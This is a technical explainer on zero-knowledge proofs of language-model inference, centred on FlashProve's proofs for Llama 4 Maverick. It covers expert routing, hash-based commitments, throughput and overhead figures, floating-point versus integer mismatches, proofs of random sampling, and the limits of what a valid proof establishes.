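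Differences in hardware can produce even larger speed ratios. noze cites a 2025 preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on a single processor core. Attestable's rate is almost 8,000 times as high, but it was achieved on an H100 GPU with a different model and a long text, so noze concludes that the ratio does not measure progress.

Some timings also leave out work that others include. Producing a single proof with zkLLM takes 1,789 seconds including the one-time commitment, more than twice the proving time alone. Spread over a thousand requests, the commitment adds about one second to each. *NANOZK* has a similar setup step, which takes 1,018 seconds for attention at width 256, compared with 184 seconds for the proof.

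A provider using zkLLM needs to commit to the model's weights only once, which takes 986 seconds. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that mistakenly multiplies this time by 2,000, as if the provider committed to the same weights again for every token of a 2,000-token reply. This adds 23 days of commitments to the 18 days of proving discussed earlier.

A few published ratios are miscalculated. According to noze, the 2026 preprint *The Cost of Intelligence* reports a proving overhead of about 1,000 times, based on a small network that takes 0.008 seconds to run and 0.6 seconds to prove, but those times give a ratio of 75.

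## How was a 400-billion-parameter model proved?

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. On a single H100 graphics processor, FlashProve produces zkSNARKs for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of those parameters per token, and Razzaq reports that the prover's work scales with the number of parameters used. The prover also batches requests after their replies are finished. It keeps the weights in the server's ordinary memory and loads them onto the graphics processor piece by piece.

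### A model made of experts

Like DeepSeek-V3, Maverick is a mixture of experts, so in some of its layers each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward networks. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) describes each such layer as having 128 routed experts and a shared expert that processes every token. A small component called the router picks one of the routed experts for each token.

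Solberg gives the model's exact size as 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion. Since a token uses one in 128 of the routed experts, these figures imply that the routed experts hold about 387 billion parameters, or 97% of the model. Each token uses about 3 billion of those, plus the 13 billion parameters that all tokens share.

FlashProve's prover records intermediate values only for the experts that ran, so it has to commit to about as many values as a 17-billion-parameter model would produce. The saving is smaller for the weights. In a text of 1,024 tokens, each expert receives an average of eight tokens, so if the router spreads its choices evenly, nearly every expert runs at least once. The prover then has to cover nearly all 400 billion weights, even for one request.

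The algebra shows where the saving comes from. Let $S_{ie}$ be 1 if token $i$ goes to expert $e$ and 0 otherwise. If expert $e$ has the weight matrix $W_e$, a matrix product in this layer has the entries

$$Y_{ik} = \sum_{e}\sum_{j} S_{ie}\, X_{ij}\, (W_e)_{jk}.$$

This sum has 128 times as many terms as a product with a single matrix. But each row of $S$ contains a single 1, so the terms for the other 127 experts are zero and a prover can skip them.

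Some systems benefit less. Solberg's Sable took 121.8 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen3-32B, an ordinary model, and 84.7 seconds for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. A tenfold drop in active parameters saved less than a third of the time. Per active parameter and token, Solberg finds FlashProve 6 to 11 times as fast as Sable on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

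### Proving the choice of expert

The proof must also show that $S$ is correct. Otherwise, a provider could load only a few experts, send every token to one of them, and save most of the memory the model needs.

Suppose a layer has three experts, and the router gives them scores 14, 31 and 22 for some token. The correct row of $S$ is $(0, 1, 0)$. A prover can show that each entry is 0 or 1, that the entries add up to 1, and that the row picks out the score $0 \cdot 14 + 1 \cdot 31 + 0 \cdot 22 = 31$. The prover then uses range lookups on the differences 17 and 9 to show that no other score is higher, as in the proof of a greedy token choice.

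Unlike a reply, however, the choice of expert is not public. From each revealed choice, the verifier would learn that one of the router's secret scores was higher than 127 others, and over many requests this could expose a lot about the router's weights. According to 孙, FlashProve checks that the router picked the right expert without revealing which one it was. So neither the content nor the size of the proof can depend on how many tokens each expert received. The architecture, including the number of experts, is public.

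Each token has one routed expert, so a proof of the maximum is enough and a proof of sorting like the one in ZK-DeepSeek is unnecessary.

### Softmax, activations and normalization

FlashProve proves a version of Meta's model that a third party had compressed to 4-bit weights, rather than the original. It first converts this version into a function on integers. Solberg describes the function's non-linear steps as table-based, as in Sable. The forward pass then consists of integer arithmetic, roundings and table lookups, and the prover has to account for each one.

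In such a design, lookups and range checks prove softmax, activations and normalization as described in earlier sections. FlashProve mainly changes the finite field in which these proofs run.

That field, called Goldilocks, is the integers modulo $2^{64} - 2^{32} + 1$. One element fits into a single machine word, whereas an element of zkLLM's field takes four, and multiplying two of those takes many more steps. Goldilocks also has room for large sums. Adding 32,768 products of signed 16-bit integers can give $2^{45}$, which is a tiny part of the Goldilocks range but about 16,000 times too large for Sable's 31-bit field. Sable therefore restricts its matrix products to 8-bit inputs.

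A 64-bit field is too small for FlashProve's target of 128-bit security, so the system has to either draw its challenges from an extension field, as with other small primes, or repeat its checks.

### A commitment made of hashes

FlashProve commits to the weights with error-correcting codes and hash functions instead of elliptic curves. A Reed–Solomon code treats a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and records the polynomial's values at many more points than it has coefficients. For example, the list $(3, 5)$ becomes $3 + 5X$, whose values at the points 1 to 8 are

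$$8,\ 13,\ 18,\ 23,\ 28,\ 33,\ 38,\ 43.$$

If a prover changes the 5 to a 6, all eight values change. Two different polynomials with $k$ coefficients agree at no more than $k - 1$ points, so changing a single weight changes most of the code. A verifier who checks a modest number of random positions will almost certainly detect the change.

The prover hashes the values, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. The hashes form a Merkle tree, and the last one, the root, commits the prover to all the values. To open one position, the prover sends its value and the neighboring hashes on the path to the root, about 30 hashes for a billion values. A proximity test then shows that the committed values match a low-degree polynomial at all but at most a few positions.

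All these openings make the proofs large. A FlashProve proof is about 100 times the size of a zkLLM proof for a text twice as long.

Openings also reveal something about the weights, so the prover must add random numbers. Suppose it adds a random term $rX^2$ to the polynomial above. The value at 1 becomes $8 + r$, which looks random. If the prover later opens position 2, it reveals $13 + 4r$. The verifier can multiply the first value by 4 and subtract the second, which gives 19 for every $r$. For hidden coefficients $a$ and $b$, this is $3a + 2b$, so the verifier has learned an equation about the secret list. Adding more random terms allows more openings, but any fixed number of terms protects only a limited number of openings.

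This explains why a FlashProve commitment can be used only a limited number of times. According to Solberg, it can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests. At 24 requests per batch, that is 16.5 million requests, consistent with the figure of roughly 16 million in the first section. The limit applies to batches because all requests in a batch share the same openings of the weights. A provider that proved every request separately would therefore use up the commitment after 688,127 requests.

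One graphics processor would need almost five years to prove that many batches. A provider with a thousand processors would need less than two days, then another 39 minutes to make a new commitment, which clients would have to download. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a commitment that can be used for any number of proofs. Sable's can too, but only because Sable assumes public weights. Solberg estimates that with closed weights, Sable's proofs would leak them after about 20,000 requests.

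### Proving in batches after the reply

Before any requests arrive, the provider encodes the weights and commits to them. It keeps about 2.15 GB of data from this step. The 6.5 MB that each client downloads once contains the commitment and two proofs about it. The rest happens after the model has answered:

1. The provider sends the reply immediately and stores it with the prompt.
2. Later, separate hardware collects up to 64 such requests into a batch and runs the integer model on them again, recording the intermediate values.
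3. The weights stay in the server's main memory, where they take up about 232 GB. The prover loads them onto the graphics processor one segment at a time, since the processor has only 80 GB.
4. The prover commits to the intermediate values, proves each request's computation, and opens the weight commitment once for the whole batch.
5. Each client receives its own proof.

As in any transcript proof, a single pass over the finished text is enough. The server needs about 290 GB of main memory, an amount common in machines with an H100. Storing all the weights in GPU memory would take at least three GPUs.

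Proving later means a delay of several minutes, plus the time it takes to fill a batch. As 孙 points out, a client could receive a tampered reply and act on it before a failed check reveals the problem. If an attacker uses replies to smuggle out information, the proof comes too late to stop it.

### What "tokens per second" counts

The reported speed of about 110 tokens a second counts every position in every text, including the prompt. Each request in the test had a window of 1,024 tokens, so a batch of 24 had 24,576 positions. Razzaq cites 111.23 tokens a second for such batches, which works out to 221 seconds per batch.

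By default, however, each proof checks only one output token, the one that follows the window. It confirms that the committed model gives this token the highest score. The number of output tokens checked per second is therefore far lower:

| Requests per batch | Time per batch | Positions per second | Output tokens checked, by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 s | 17.4 | One every 59 s |
| 24 | 221 s | 111.2 | One every 9.2 s |
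| 64 | 531 s | 123.3 | One every 8.3 s |

FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply. 孙 reports that this took no measurable extra time, which is expected because the pass already computes the scores at every position. In that test, the proofs checked 39.1 reply tokens a second. At about 223 seconds per batch, this implies that roughly 360 of the 1,024 positions in each window belonged to the reply. The two settings check different things, however, because the every-token option, as Solberg notes, accepts tokens by a looser criterion than greedy choice.

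The figure of 39 tokens a second is the right one for a customer who wants a whole reply checked, though it is likely to change with the length of the prompt. The figure of 111 is better for comparison with other provers because it counts all positions, as Sable's rates do.

If the time for a batch is a fixed part plus an equal amount for each request, the measurements for 1 and 24 requests give a fixed part of 52 seconds and 7 seconds per request. For 64 requests this predicts 503 seconds, about 5% less than the measured 531. Most of the fixed part is probably work on the weights, because the prover has to cover nearly all of them whatever the batch size. At 7 seconds per request, even a very large batch could not exceed 145 tokens a second. The gain from 24 to 64 requests is already small, and Razzaq reports that batches of 64 are unreliable on 80 GB cards.

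FlashProve's speed advantage is smaller than the size of its model suggests. Multiplying its proving rate by the number of active parameters gives about 1.8 trillion parameters a second, compared with 1.6 to 2.4 trillion for Attestable on a 31-billion-parameter model, also on one H100 and with longer texts. Solberg similarly finds that FlashProve takes about as long per active parameter and token as Sable does on ordinary models, though on different hardware and with zero-knowledge included. FlashProve's main advance is that it can prove a model on a graphics processor with only a fifth of the memory the model would need at one byte per parameter, and the work required grows with the number of active parameters.

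### How it compares with ordinary inference

Anthropic's team compared the prover with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, which ran an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. Proving a batch of 24 texts took about 72 times as much GPU time as processing them with vLLM. At the heaviest load tested, the ratio rose to about 94, presumably because vLLM uses its hardware more efficiently when it is busy. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) gives the range as 70 to 95.

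These ratios count only vLLM's time for prefill, the stage in which the model reads a whole text in one pass. Generating a reply one token at a time usually takes more GPU time than reading a text of the same length, so for requests with long replies, the overhead relative to the complete service should be lower than 72.

According to Constantin, the only earlier proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. 孙 identifies the system as VerInf, an open-source project:

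| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for proving | One DGX Spark, a desktop computer from Nvidia | One H100 and 24 processor cores |
| Proving about 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | 59 s alone, or 9.2 s per request in a batch of 24 |
| Proof size | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB |
| Verification | 17.7 hours on 20 cores | 17 s on 24 threads |

FlashProve's prover is about 900 times as fast as VerInf's for a single text and 5,700 times as fast in batches, but it ran on an H100, which is much more powerful than VerInf's DGX Spark, and the two systems did not prove exactly the same task. The other rows of the table are better evidence of progress. Proof size, which doesn't depend on the hardware, fell by a factor of 5,000. VerInf's proof is 40% as large as the 232 GB of weights, and checking it took longer than producing it, so few clients could have used it.

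Checking a FlashProve proof is barely faster with more processor cores. Pogorelec reports that it takes 21 seconds on one thread and 17 seconds on 24, so about four fifths of the verifier's work evidently runs in sequence.

### What the team proved in Lean

A proof system can look correct but contain a mistake that lets a dishonest prover pass verification. The risk was greater here because Anthropic's model Claude, whose design choices can be hard to audit, helped build the system. Constantin reports that the team therefore wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

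The Lean proofs cover completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge for the protocol. All three are necessary, since a verifier that rejected everything would be perfectly sound but not complete, and one that accepted an empty message would be complete and zero-knowledge but not sound.

Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a related project by one of FlashProve's co-authors. Dalal used Claude to formalize the main theorems behind VEIL, which adds zero-knowledge to hash-based proof systems while increasing the prover's work by only about 3%. Those theorems rested on thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments, in which a human reader can easily miss an error.

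A theorem about a protocol doesn't guarantee that the program a client runs is correct. The FlashProve team therefore wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. This verifier is slow, so the team also wrote a fast one in C++ for everyday use, which is the one that takes 17 seconds. Pogorelec reports that both gave the same result on every test proof.

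That agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker than a theorem. An attacker would look for an unusual proof that the C++ program accepts by mistake, and no set of test proofs can rule out that one exists. If a lot depends on the result, a client can run the slower Lean verifier on the same proof.

The prover is not formally verified. This does not endanger soundness, because the soundness theorem has to hold for every prover, including a malicious one. A bug could still make the prover fail on honest requests or leak the weights, for instance by reusing random numbers. The provider, who has the most to lose from a leak, therefore relies on ordinary code review and testing.

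FlashProve exists as a technical report, a protocol in Lean, and the code that runs, and according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that all three match. Lean verifies that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that those definitions describe Llama 4 Maverick. If the Lean version of the model left out a rounding step, for example, the theorem would be true of a slightly different model. Someone has to compare the statements by hand, and the team supplies an interactive visualizer to help.

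This applies to machine-written Lean code in general. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that such code is an important signal, but that readers should run some tests before relying on it.

### Limits of the prototype

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt. Many ordinary requests are longer. A provider can't split a long text into separate windows to get around the limit, because each token depends on everything before it. Raising the limit would also lower the speed, because attention's share of the work grows with the length of the text.

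The proof covers the integer model, which does not always choose the same token as the floating-point version that a provider would normally serve. It covers choosing the highest-scoring token, or the looser check for stored replies, but not random sampling. Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check where a reply ends, so a provider could cut a reply short and still have a valid proof of the shorter reply.

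## Does the proved model compute the same outputs as the served one?

The proved model sometimes picks different tokens from the served one, because providers serve models in floating-point arithmetic while the proofs cover a version that uses exact integers. Solberg cites mismatches between FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of Wikipedia text. The figure for his own system, Sable, is 13.7%. A provider that answers with the floating-point model can therefore honestly run the right weights and still be unable to prove its reply.

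### Why floating-point sums depend on their order

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so almost every addition involves rounding. Suppose a processor keeps three digits and a model is choosing between two tokens. Token A's score is $10.0 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04$, and token B's is 10.1. If the processor adds from left to right, 10.04 rounds back to 10.0 every time, and B scores higher. If it adds the four small numbers first, it gets 0.16, the total of 10.16 rounds to 10.2, and A scores higher.

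With integers at a scale of 100, A's score is 1,016 in any order, and B's is 1,010. But integers don't help if the scale is too coarse. At a scale of 10, each 0.04 rounds to 0, so A's score is 100 and B's is 101. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, so the rest of the reply can change too.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends mainly on how many requests the server handles together. This batch size determines how the processor splits long sums, so other users' traffic can change a reply. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a summary of work by the company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs.

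This variation is mostly not random. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), repeated runs with the same hardware, software and batch size produced identical bits. The only exceptions came from a few kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) for models with compressed integer weights. These kernels let parallel threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish.

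### Where the integer model loses accuracy

An integer model differs from the original because of rounding in the weights, the rescaling steps, the lookup tables and the softmax normalization.

Sable stores weights as integers from −127 to 127, with one power-of-two scale per matrix column. If the largest weight in a column is 0.9, the step size is 1/128, and a weight of 0.013 becomes 2/128, which is 20% too large. At zkLLM's scale of 65,536, the same weight is off by 0.004%. Sable's small field makes its arithmetic faster but requires inputs this small, which reduces accuracy.

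Each rescaling adds an error of up to half a step, or 1/131,072 at zkLLM's scale. Tables add more error: Sable's table of exponentials has a step size of 1/1,024, so any exponential below 1/2,048 of the largest in its row becomes zero. Losing one such position hardly matters. But if 10,000 positions in a long text each had an exponential 0.0004 times the largest, together they should get four times the weight of the highest-scoring position, and the integer model would give them no weight.

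In *NANOZK*'s 12-layer test model, error grows more slowly than the number of approximated layers. The paper reports a typical error of 0.00005 with lookup approximations in one layer and 0.00014, less than three times as much, with approximations in all 12.

### zkLLM's error bound for attention

Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the error that zkAttn, their softmax protocol, introduces. The error is the sum of the absolute differences from the exact softmax across one row of $n$ attention weights.

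One source of error is the constant that the prover subtracts from each row, which it rounds to an integer. At zkLLM's scale of $2^{64}$, this contributes less than $10^{-19}$. Nearly all of the error comes from the digit tables. Let $\sigma$ be the scale of the scores as before, $\theta$ the scale of the final weights, and $J$ the number of digits that have a full table of exponentials. Scores more than $B_{\text{cut}}$ below the constant get a weight of zero, and the lowest digits, whose exponential the protocol replaces with 1, cover a range of $B_{\text{low}}$. Leaving out the rounding of the constant, the bound is

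$$\varepsilon_{\text{attn}} \approx \left(e^{B_{\text{low}}/(J\sigma)} + \frac{e^{B_{\text{cut}}/(J\sigma)}}{2\,\theta^{1/J}}\right)^{J} - 1 \;+\; (n-1)\,e^{-B_{\text{cut}}/\sigma}.$$

The last term covers the weights that the protocol sets to zero. The fraction covers rounding in the tables, where each entry can be off by one half, which matters most for the smallest entries. The term with $B_{\text{low}}$ covers the lowest digits.

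A higher cutoff discards fewer small weights, but the tables then have to reach further down, where rounding does more damage. The best compromise is

$$B_{\text{cut}} = \frac{\sigma}{J+1}\bigl(J \ln(2n) + \ln\theta\bigr), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{attn}} = O\!\left(J\left(\frac{n}{\theta}\right)^{\frac{1}{J+1}}\right).$$

If the lowest digits are negligible, the leading part of the bound is $\frac{J+1}{2}(2n/\theta)^{1/(J+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, $J$ is the number of full tables, and $\theta$ is the output scale. For 2,048 tokens and one full table, a scale of $2^{16}$ gives 0.25, which is far too much, while $2^{26}$ gives 0.008. Splitting that table into two smaller ones at the larger scale raises the bound to 0.06, so the designer has to trade accuracy against table size. Longer texts need a larger $\theta$, in proportion to $n$, to keep the same bound.

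Sun and colleagues report a total error of about 0.01 in their experiments, which they compare to the rounding error of 16-bit floating-point numbers. An error of 0.01 in one row changes each attention output by at most 0.01 times the largest value in the corresponding column of $V$. The same $\varepsilon_{\text{attn}}$ sets the tolerance for the row sums, so coarser tables also give a dishonest prover more freedom.

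### Measured effects on language models

The usual measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Sun and colleagues measured it on C4, a large collection of web text, before and after quantization:

| Model | Original | Quantized | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
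| OPT-125M | 26.56 | 26.65 | 0.34% |
| OPT-13B | 12.06 | 12.07 | 0.08% |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.036 | 7.049 | 0.18% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.520 | 6.528 | 0.12% |

*NANOZK* reports a change of less than 0.0001, the limit of its measurement precision, in all six combinations of three models and two datasets. The models include GPT-2 Medium and TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), and the datasets are WikiText-2 and C4, in 128-token pieces. The result concerns the lookup approximations, and these models are far wider than any layer *NANOZK* has proved in full. *NANOZK* attributes its advantage over zkLLM to more precise tables. zkLLM's tables have $2^{16}$ entries, although *NANOZK* lists them as 8-bit.

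Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve causes no significant loss in accuracy for GPT-2 and Gemma 3. The system's documentation, *deep prove*, gives a cosine similarity of at least 99.6% between the outputs of the 12-bit version of GPT-2 and those of the floating-point original. At 99.6%, the two output vectors are still about 5 degrees apart and, if they have the same length, differ by about 9% of that length. The figure doesn't measure how often the top token changes.

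Sable's perplexity on WikiText-2 is 8.3% higher than the original's, and Solberg traces about a third of this gap to storing queries and keys in 8 bits. For two Qwen3 models, he chose how to divide the scale between queries and keys for each group of heads separately. This removed 53% of the gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23% for Qwen3-32B without adding proving work. Both models stayed within 1.6 points of the original on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and within 1.7 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

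An integer model can therefore be about as capable as the original and still often choose different tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, swapping those probabilities hardly affects perplexity but changes the greedy choice. At a mismatch rate of 6.8%, only about 3% of 50-token replies would match throughout if mismatches were independent. The actual share is probably higher, because models tend to be more certain about their own replies than about Wikipedia text. Token agreement is more relevant to proofs than perplexity, but Sun and colleagues do not report it.

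### Serving the integer model itself

The simplest way to make the served outputs match the proved ones is to answer customers with the integer model. The provider then has to give up its usual floating-point software, and customers get the integer model's accuracy. Sable has a serving engine that computes exactly the function its prover proves. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in that engine.

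If the provider keeps serving the floating-point model, failed proofs can also leak information. Song notes that whether an honest provider can produce a proof depends on hidden activations, for instance on how close two scores were. Any failure rate above zero therefore reveals something about the secrets after enough requests, even if the proofs themselves reveal nothing.

### Making floating-point inference repeatable

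The alternative is to make the floating-point model give the same bits every time. Batch-invariant kernels do this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 requests in the Thinking Machines test produced the same output.

Reports of how much this slows a server vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a throughput loss of about 61.5% for Thinking Machines' first version and 34% for a later one in SGLang, a program for serving models. Cankaya gives about 20% for the same Thinking Machines work, so the two evidently measure different things. *CoRun* (2026) found losses of up to 74%. In *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output slowed a batch of 11 by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the kernels it built for its V4 model.

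*Vosti* (2026) found mismatched scores even in the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang when it varied batch sizes, the reuse of earlier results, and whether the server read a text in one pass or generated it token by token. The last difference would be a problem for transcript proofs, but integer sums avoid it because they are exact.

Newer proposals avoid special kernels for most operations. *CoRun* pads batches to a fixed shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout only for the request that must be repeatable. *LLM-42* generates tokens quickly, checks them against a repeatable computation, and rolls back if they differ.

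Cankaya leaves the server's software unchanged and records what a checker needs to repeat the run: the hardware model, weights, software versions, division of work among processors, and batch size at each step. A program running on a CPU can then use this record to imitate the GPU's rounding. For an attention block of Qwen3-4B with a 4,000-token text, the program's results matched the real hardware's in all 71 million numbers compared.

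This mainly helps checkers who have the weights and can rerun the model. A zero-knowledge prover would have to prove every rounding the hardware performs. On an A100, the processor adds eight products at a time to a running total and cuts off the excess digits after each group. A sum of 4,096 products therefore involves 512 roundings, whereas an integer model needs only one. The matrix product from the second section, with its 16.8 million outputs, would require 8.6 billion roundings. It would no longer be purely arithmetic, and sumcheck would lose most of its advantage.

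Song's FlashProve-Next tolerates small rounding differences instead of reproducing them. The server runs its normal floating-point software and records intermediate values. The prover then commits to these values, and a hash selects random blocks of the computation. For each selected block, the prover shows that the recorded output is within a permitted rounding error of the correct result for the recorded input. Because every block starts from recorded values, errors do not accumulate across blocks. In tests with five models, honest runs stayed within the limits in all 1.85 million blocks of matrix products and 1.96 million rows of other operations.

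The guarantee is much weaker than ordinary soundness, though. With the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering this threshold from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. Statistical checks that compare tokens with a reference run, such as the one by Karvonen and colleagues, also tolerate numerical noise, but the verifier needs the weights.

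### What a proof of random sampling has to fix

When a model picks tokens at random, a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. A proof has to fix the temperature as well as the random number, because a provider that could set the temperature afterward could change which token the model picks. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, and the model picks the first if a random number between 0 and 1 is below that token's probability. If the random number is 0.8, the model picks the second token at temperature 1, where the first has a probability of 0.73, but picks the first at temperature 0.5, where its probability is 0.88.

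Sable makes the temperature part of the public statement, in a decoding policy that also sets the maximum length and the tokens that end a reply. It derives the seed for all random numbers from

$$r = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{label},\, n_c,\, C,\, \mathrm{SHA256}(x),\, \text{policy}),$$

where the label is a fixed word, $n_c$ is a random number from the client, $C$ is the commitment to the weights and $x$ is the prompt. A hash of $r$ and the token's position then gives the random number for each token. The provider cannot change the seed without changing the model, the prompt or the policy, all of which the client checks. It could still refuse to answer until a client's number leads to a reply it likes, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

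Sable's integer probabilities also slightly change which tokens can appear. If a token's probability is less than about 1/8,192 of the top token's, it rounds to zero and the model never picks that token.

In Song's system, the provider commits in advance to the sampling rule and a secret key for the random numbers. The provider also contributes a random number to each request, and the system does not prevent it from trying several. The first version does not support sampling settings chosen by the user. FlashProve does not cover random sampling, and zkLLM leaves out the choice of tokens.

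### When a proved claim about real numbers is false

The proofs described so far make claims about integers, so rounding cannot make those claims false. Other proofs make claims about a network's behavior over a range of real-valued inputs, for example that no small change to an image alters its classification. *Azkaban* (Baluta et al., 2026) points out that rounding can make such a claim false even when the proof is valid, and that earlier protocols overlooked this. Fixed-point arithmetic in a finite field worsens the problem because it loses more precision.

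Suppose a classification is safe if $0.55x - 0.64y$ is positive whenever $x$ is at least 1.1 and $y$ is at most 1. The smallest possible value is $0.605 - 0.64 = -0.035$, so the classification is not safe. But a system that rounds everything to one decimal place uses 0.6 for both coefficients. It computes $0.6 \cdot 1.1 = 0.66$, rounds this to 0.7, and subtracts 0.6. The result is 0.1, and the prover can give a valid proof of that calculation.

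Interval arithmetic prevents this by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The number 0.55 becomes the interval from 0.5 to 0.6, and 0.64 becomes the interval from 0.6 to 0.7. The smallest value of the first product is 0.55, which rounds down to 0.5, and the largest value of the second is 0.7. The lower bound on their difference is therefore 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and the system issues no certificate. Azkaban provides interval operations for sums of products and for division in finite fields, and applies them to feed-forward and convolutional networks.

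Wide intervals can also block true claims. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports a severe case outside zero-knowledge proofs. An established analysis tool lost most of its certificates on three of five models when it accounted for rounding, even though it did its own calculations in double precision.

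## What does a valid proof leave unproved?

Even if the served and proved models match exactly, a valid proof shows only that the weights behind the commitment $C$ turn the prompt $x$ into the output $y$ under the architecture $A$. It does not show how the provider trained those weights, whether an auditor has tested them, or whether the output is true, though a further commitment or proof can often help answer these questions.

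### The weights behind the commitment

$C$ fixes the model's weights but does not show where they came from. A provider could copy the weights from a competitor or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior, and every proof would still be valid. *NANOZK* explicitly leaves training and data poisoning out of scope.

Proving the training of a large model would take far too long. zkLLM takes 0.39 seconds per token to prove a forward pass of Llama-2-13B, which Meta trained on about 2 trillion tokens. At that rate, proving just the forward passes would take one graphics processor about 25,000 years. In 2024, Sun and colleagues thought proofs of training might be impractical for language models, since earlier work had covered networks with at most several thousand parameters. Fine-tuning is more manageable, and VeriLoRA offers proofs for it. A provider that fine-tunes a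 published model could therefore prove how it produced the new model from the published one.

It is much easier to show that the served weights are the ones an auditor tested. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders currently have no way to confirm this, whereas operating systems have reproducible builds, in which each component has a hash value to compare. With secret weights, $C$ can play the role of that hash value:

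1. The provider publishes $C$ before the audit.
2. The auditor picks the test questions, and the provider proves every answer against $C$.
3. The auditor's report names $C$ next to the results.
4. Customers check the proofs of their own replies against the same $C$.

A provider that swapped the weights after the audit would have to publish a different commitment, which customers would notice. For the second step, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) package the proofs for a whole dataset into an attestation that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated score for accuracy or fairness. The provider must commit before it knows the questions, because otherwise it could train the weights on them. The auditor also has to test the integer version of the model, because $C$ covers that version.

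A FlashProve commitment expires after about 16 million requests. The audit report names only the expired commitment, so the provider would have to prove that the new one contains the same weights. One way is to prove that the multilinear extensions of the two lists of weights have the same value at a random point.

A proof of one reply also doesn't verify replies that come without a proof. According to Razzaq, Anthropic suggests that regulators could use provable inference to ensure that providers serve only approved models. Regulators would also need a complete count of the replies from another source to do this.

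Gong, Liu and Li (2026) showed in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a proof can be valid even when the committed weights do little computation. Customers should therefore judge a model by test scores tied to $C$ rather than by its declared size.

### The question and the answer

If the committed model wrongly answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the proof that it gave that answer is still valid. An attestation can show that the model gets 90% of a test set right, but not whether a particular reply is correct. Customers still have to check important facts elsewhere.

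Whether a valid proof shows that the prompt reached the model unchanged depends on what the statement includes. In a blog post, Kind lists four properties a customer might want: the right input, the right parameters, the right model and an unaltered output. If the input $x$ and output $y$ are both public, the client can check the proof against its own copies, and the check fails if anyone changed either in transit.

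However, chat services usually put their own instructions, the system prompt $s$, in front of the customer's text. Kind claims that Anthropic has silently modified inputs in this kind of way. If the provider keeps $s$ secret and nothing fixes it, the proof only shows that *some* $s$ leads to the reply. That is a very weak claim, because $s$ could be an instruction to ignore the question and repeat a given sentence. The remedy is a second commitment, $C_s$, which changes the statement to this:

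> The prover knows $W$, $r$, $s$ and $r_s$ such that $\mathrm{Com}(W; r) = C$, $\mathrm{Com}(s; r_s) = C_s$ and $y = A(W, s \,\|\, x)$.

Here $s \,\|\, x$ means the system prompt followed by the customer's prompt. An auditor could read $s$ once in confidence, and customers would then only have to check that $C_s$ stays the same. In a longer conversation, the full input also includes the earlier messages and any documents the service adds.

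In systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT, the public input is the embedded prompt, a matrix of numbers, and the proof doesn't show that this matrix matches the words the client sent. The client can't check the match itself if the embedding table, which is part of the model's weights, is secret. In that case, the proof has to include the embedding step, as it does in zkAgent.

### Proofs in parts

When a system proves each layer separately, a cheating provider only has to get one false proof accepted, so the error probabilities add up. For a model with 32 layers, *NANOZK* counts 34 parts, including the embedding and the output. At a security level of 128 bits, it bounds the total error by

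$$3 \cdot 34 \cdot 2^{-128} \approx 3 \times 10^{-37}.$$

This bound holds only if the parts are linked. The chain of hashes described earlier links each layer's output to the next layer's input. Without a link for the weights too, a provider could prove the sixth layer with weights it never committed to. *NANOZK* therefore publishes the root of a Merkle tree over all the weights, and each proof shows that its layer's weights belong to that tree. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, recursion merges the parts into one proof, but the merging steps must still check that neighboring parts fit together.

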